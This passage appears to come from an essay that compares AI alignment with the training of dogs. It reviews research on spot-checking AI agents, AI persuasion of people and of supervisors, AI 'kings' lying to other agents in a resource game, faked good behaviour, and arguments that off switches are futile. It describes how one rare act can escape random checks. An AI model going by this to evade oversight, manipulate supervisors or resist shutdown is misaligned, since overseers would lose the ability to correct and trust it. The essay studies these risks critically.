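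People could respond by checking a random sample of the agent's real work, without letting it know which tasks they will check. Carlsmith describes a version of this. If people check one task in twenty and the agent misbehaves on a hundred, there is about a 0.6% chance that they check none of those hundred. If it misbehaves only once, there is a 95% chance that they don't check that task. Random checks therefore work well against repeated small harms but poorly against a single disastrous act.

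AI systems can also copy themselves and work very fast. A guide dog with a bad habit endangers one handler, while a fault in a popular AI system can appear in millions of places before anyone notices. But copying also helps evaluators. A trainer might get thirty chances to see whether a guide dog refuses a dangerous order. Evaluators can give an AI system 3,000 such orders, starting from the same state each time. A system that wrongly obeyed one in a thousand would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. This advantage shrinks if each copy keeps learning after release, as Minai expects.

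### Changing what the principal wants

An agent that can change what its principal wants can satisfy those wants without the principal directing it. Owners change what dogs want on a small scale when they give a dog enough biscuits at the vet's that it enjoys going. AI systems could change what people want by talking to them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it and then rated their agreement again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6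 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

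Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These people had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for any purpose. After four weeks, it began to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Among other users, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

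The covert chatbot had few opportunities. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. When it did, it typically wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Some of the contrast arises because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade.

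This is good news for anyone worried that a company could quietly change millions of votes by altering a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about people who supervise AI agents, because a supervisor talks to the agent about its work all day, which gives the agent many chances to argue for its plan. Persuasion fades over several months, but that helps little if the supervisor has to approve the plan the same day.

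People have defences that dogs lack. Supervisors can write down their own view first and limit the length of the agent's arguments, though shorter arguments may leave out useful information. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly to see whether its answers become more political. These defences should still allow agents to change people's minds. A patient who learns that a drug is dangerous and no longer wants it is still in control of their treatment, provided that the information is true.

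### Humans who serve ants

Most of the worries so far are that the stronger party will not do what the weaker one wants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks what the weaker party might lose even if the stronger one did what it wanted. Conitzer imagines seven memoirs by people whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. In each, the people try to do what the ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. Researchers usually think of aligning AI with people in the same way.

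| Memoir | What the humans do for the ants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and kill anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die |
| 2 | Whatever earns the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters so that they can kill more |
| 3 | The usual tasks, with science only in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
| 4 | Give information but never intervene | They cannot explain infection to an ant |
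| 5 | Only things an ant could recognise, such as turning an infected ant away | They may not develop a fungicide |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council has to guess, and there may be no right answer |

Dog owners mix these policies. They open the door when the dog asks, as in the first memoir, but they decide whether to vaccinate it by judging what is good for it. By Conitzer's standard, vaccinating the dog is not alignment, because the decision follows the owner's idea of what is good for the dog rather than the dog's own.

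The memoirs show how hard it is to fix a bad instruction without causing another problem. In the fifth, the ants lose the fungicide because the rule restricts the humans' methods. If the rule specified only the result, the humans would be free to find a cure, but the ants would have to choose the right result. Rewarding humans for dead anteaters leads them to farm anteaters, and rewarding them for living ants might lead them to farm ants in conditions like those of battery chickens.

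People have a great advantage over the ants because they know there are things they do not understand. They can tell an agent to explain its plan, try it on a small scale and keep it reversible. Conitzer doubts that people could learn to understand everything important, and suggests quantum physics as an example, since they still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. But people use quantum physics to build lasers and can easily check whether a laser works. They would be in more serious trouble if they could not recognise the result. The memoirs are about ants because Conitzer cannot give an example of an option that no human could conceive of.

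The strongest conclusion from the memoirs is that people who keep control of an agent by insisting on understanding what it does for them may have to turn down some benefits, as the ants in the fifth memoir do. Conitzer accepts that this might be good enough for some people, and that many alignment researchers may have in mind AI much closer to human ability, for which their methods would still be useful.

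Conitzer also suggests that people could more comfortably trust a superintelligent AI if there are objective facts about right and wrong, because the AI would be more likely than people to discover them. That would improve the AI's decisions but would not help people direct it, just as an owner who is right to neuter a dog is still overruling the dog.

### Judging an AI by how it treats weaker agents

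People who may one day depend on an AI system's goodwill might want to see how it treats something weaker than itself. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" based on how people treat animals. In one example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. Designers reward the household robot for keeping the house clean and safe, but give it no rules about the other machines. Testers watch whether it helps, controls or sacrifices them, and ask it to justify its choices.

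The test gives an AI system four scores from 0 to 1, for using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them and preserving itself. To pass, it needs high scores for use, control and self-preservation, but its score for care only has to fall within a certain range. Suppose those three scores must be at least 0.8 and the score for care must be between 0.3 and 0.7. A robot that scores 0.9 on all three and 0.5 for care would pass, while one that scores 0.1 for use and control and 0.95 for care would fail.

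This is a fair description of how people treat animals, but it is backwards as a safety test. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that a system that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" people and avoid doing so, but their formula requires the system to be good at domination. They also suggest certifying AI systems as "Shepherd-compliant", which would make sense only if systems passed by showing restraint.

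Even a corrected test might not predict how a system would treat people, because an agent may treat different kinds of things differently. Many people who love their dogs also eat pigs. Similarly, a robot that switches off a broken toy has done nothing wrong, and doing so would not show that it would mistreat a person.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) measures one kind of restraint in an experiment where four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, each copy earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever is left. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In one version, three "peasants" take up to $30 each, and then a "king" sees what they took and can take any amount of the rest.

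Across eleven models, adding a king to games between equals reduced the share that lasted all twelve rounds by 73% on average. When the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool, the reduction was 87%. But when GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash played every role, the pool survived all five games in which the king could not lie.

But a king can show restraint without caring about the peasants. It would earn $40 and then nothing if it emptied a full pool in the first round, whereas each agent would earn $30 a round, or $360 in total, if everyone left the pool alone. In two long-lasting games that Borah describes, the kings took little until the last round, when they had no future income to protect, and then took a large share. A selfish king with some foresight would do the same. The last round is therefore a better test of care than survival, and future experiments could check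 whether the king still holds back when it has nothing to gain from restraint.

### The standard for well-behaved people and animals

Minai thinks people should stop hoping for perfect alignment. A useful general-purpose agent needs creativity, independence and the ability to learn from experience, and these traits also allow it to deceive and disobey. Minai therefore proposes "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. On this view, people should expect no more of AI than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

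Requiring acceptable behavior "almost always" realistically allows for individual mistakes. People still use guide dogs even though one occasionally stops for food. But the same error rate produces far more errors in an AI system with many copies. If the system takes a billion actions a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it does a thousand unacceptable things every day. The "almost always" standard also doesn't limit how bad the exceptions can be.

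People tolerate imperfect behaviour from animals and other people partly because they have ways to limit the damage. A dog that bites can wear a muzzle, and people who behave badly face the police and the courts. Minai expects human control of advanced AI agents to be infeasible and describes off switches as "counterproductive and futile". If Minai is right, AI agents would need to behave much better than people and trained animals, because nobody could stop them when they misbehaved.

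Minai's more useful positive proposals include designing AI agents so that they and people can understand each other, and teaching values in stages from the beginning, as owners house-train a puppy before it learns more complicated behaviour. Current developers mostly train a capable model first and correct its behaviour later, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Teaching values earlier might make them last longer, but the compassion that disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples suggests this may not be enough.

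### How human-like safe motives must be

Minai proposes making AI agents more like living creatures. Carlsmith asks whether their motives have to be human-like. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, that the world such systems would most like would be worthless to people, and that superintelligent systems could create that world.

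Carlsmith agrees that the drives may be strange and that unlimited pursuit of slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. But people need a system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, not one they could safely leave in charge of the future. Carlsmith thinks such a system could have somewhat wrong motives without being dangerous.

How much harm a wrong concept does depends on where it differs from the right one. Suppose one system values honesty and another values "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unfamiliar cases. The second system is still safe if those cases never come up, or if it merely does something odd in them. The detection dogs that alerted at trainers' marker pens made an odd mistake of this kind, which at an airport would lead to an unnecessary search. But if a dog had learned to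 report explosives only when they were in a trainer's storage bag, it would miss a bomb in a suitcase.

Working dogs support Carlsmith up to a point. An explosives dog wants a toy and knows nothing about bombs, yet it can do valuable work. But it cannot exploit the difference between its goal and its handler's. A dog that could plan well enough might hide explosives in order to find them and earn more toys.

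Carlsmith recognises that a system told to make as much money as possible without lying may find another harmful method that the rule does not cover. If the system gives the rule too little weight, it will break it when the profit is large enough, and if it gives the rule too much, it may be too cautious to be useful. A reader commenting on the essay adds that good behaviour is unsurprising from a system that cannot escape control, and is little evidence of what the system would do if it could. Carlsmith also worries that a system might fake good behaviour. He mainly hopes that systems of intermediate ability, with few opportunities to do serious harm, could help people make later ones safe, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

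Giving an AI system human-like motives would not solve the problem either. Dog owners have human motives, and they still decide whether the dog has puppies. A principal who wants final authority needs an agent that will let itself be switched off or retrained. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, as Carlsmith notes, so a safe AI system would have to be quite unlike a person in this respect.
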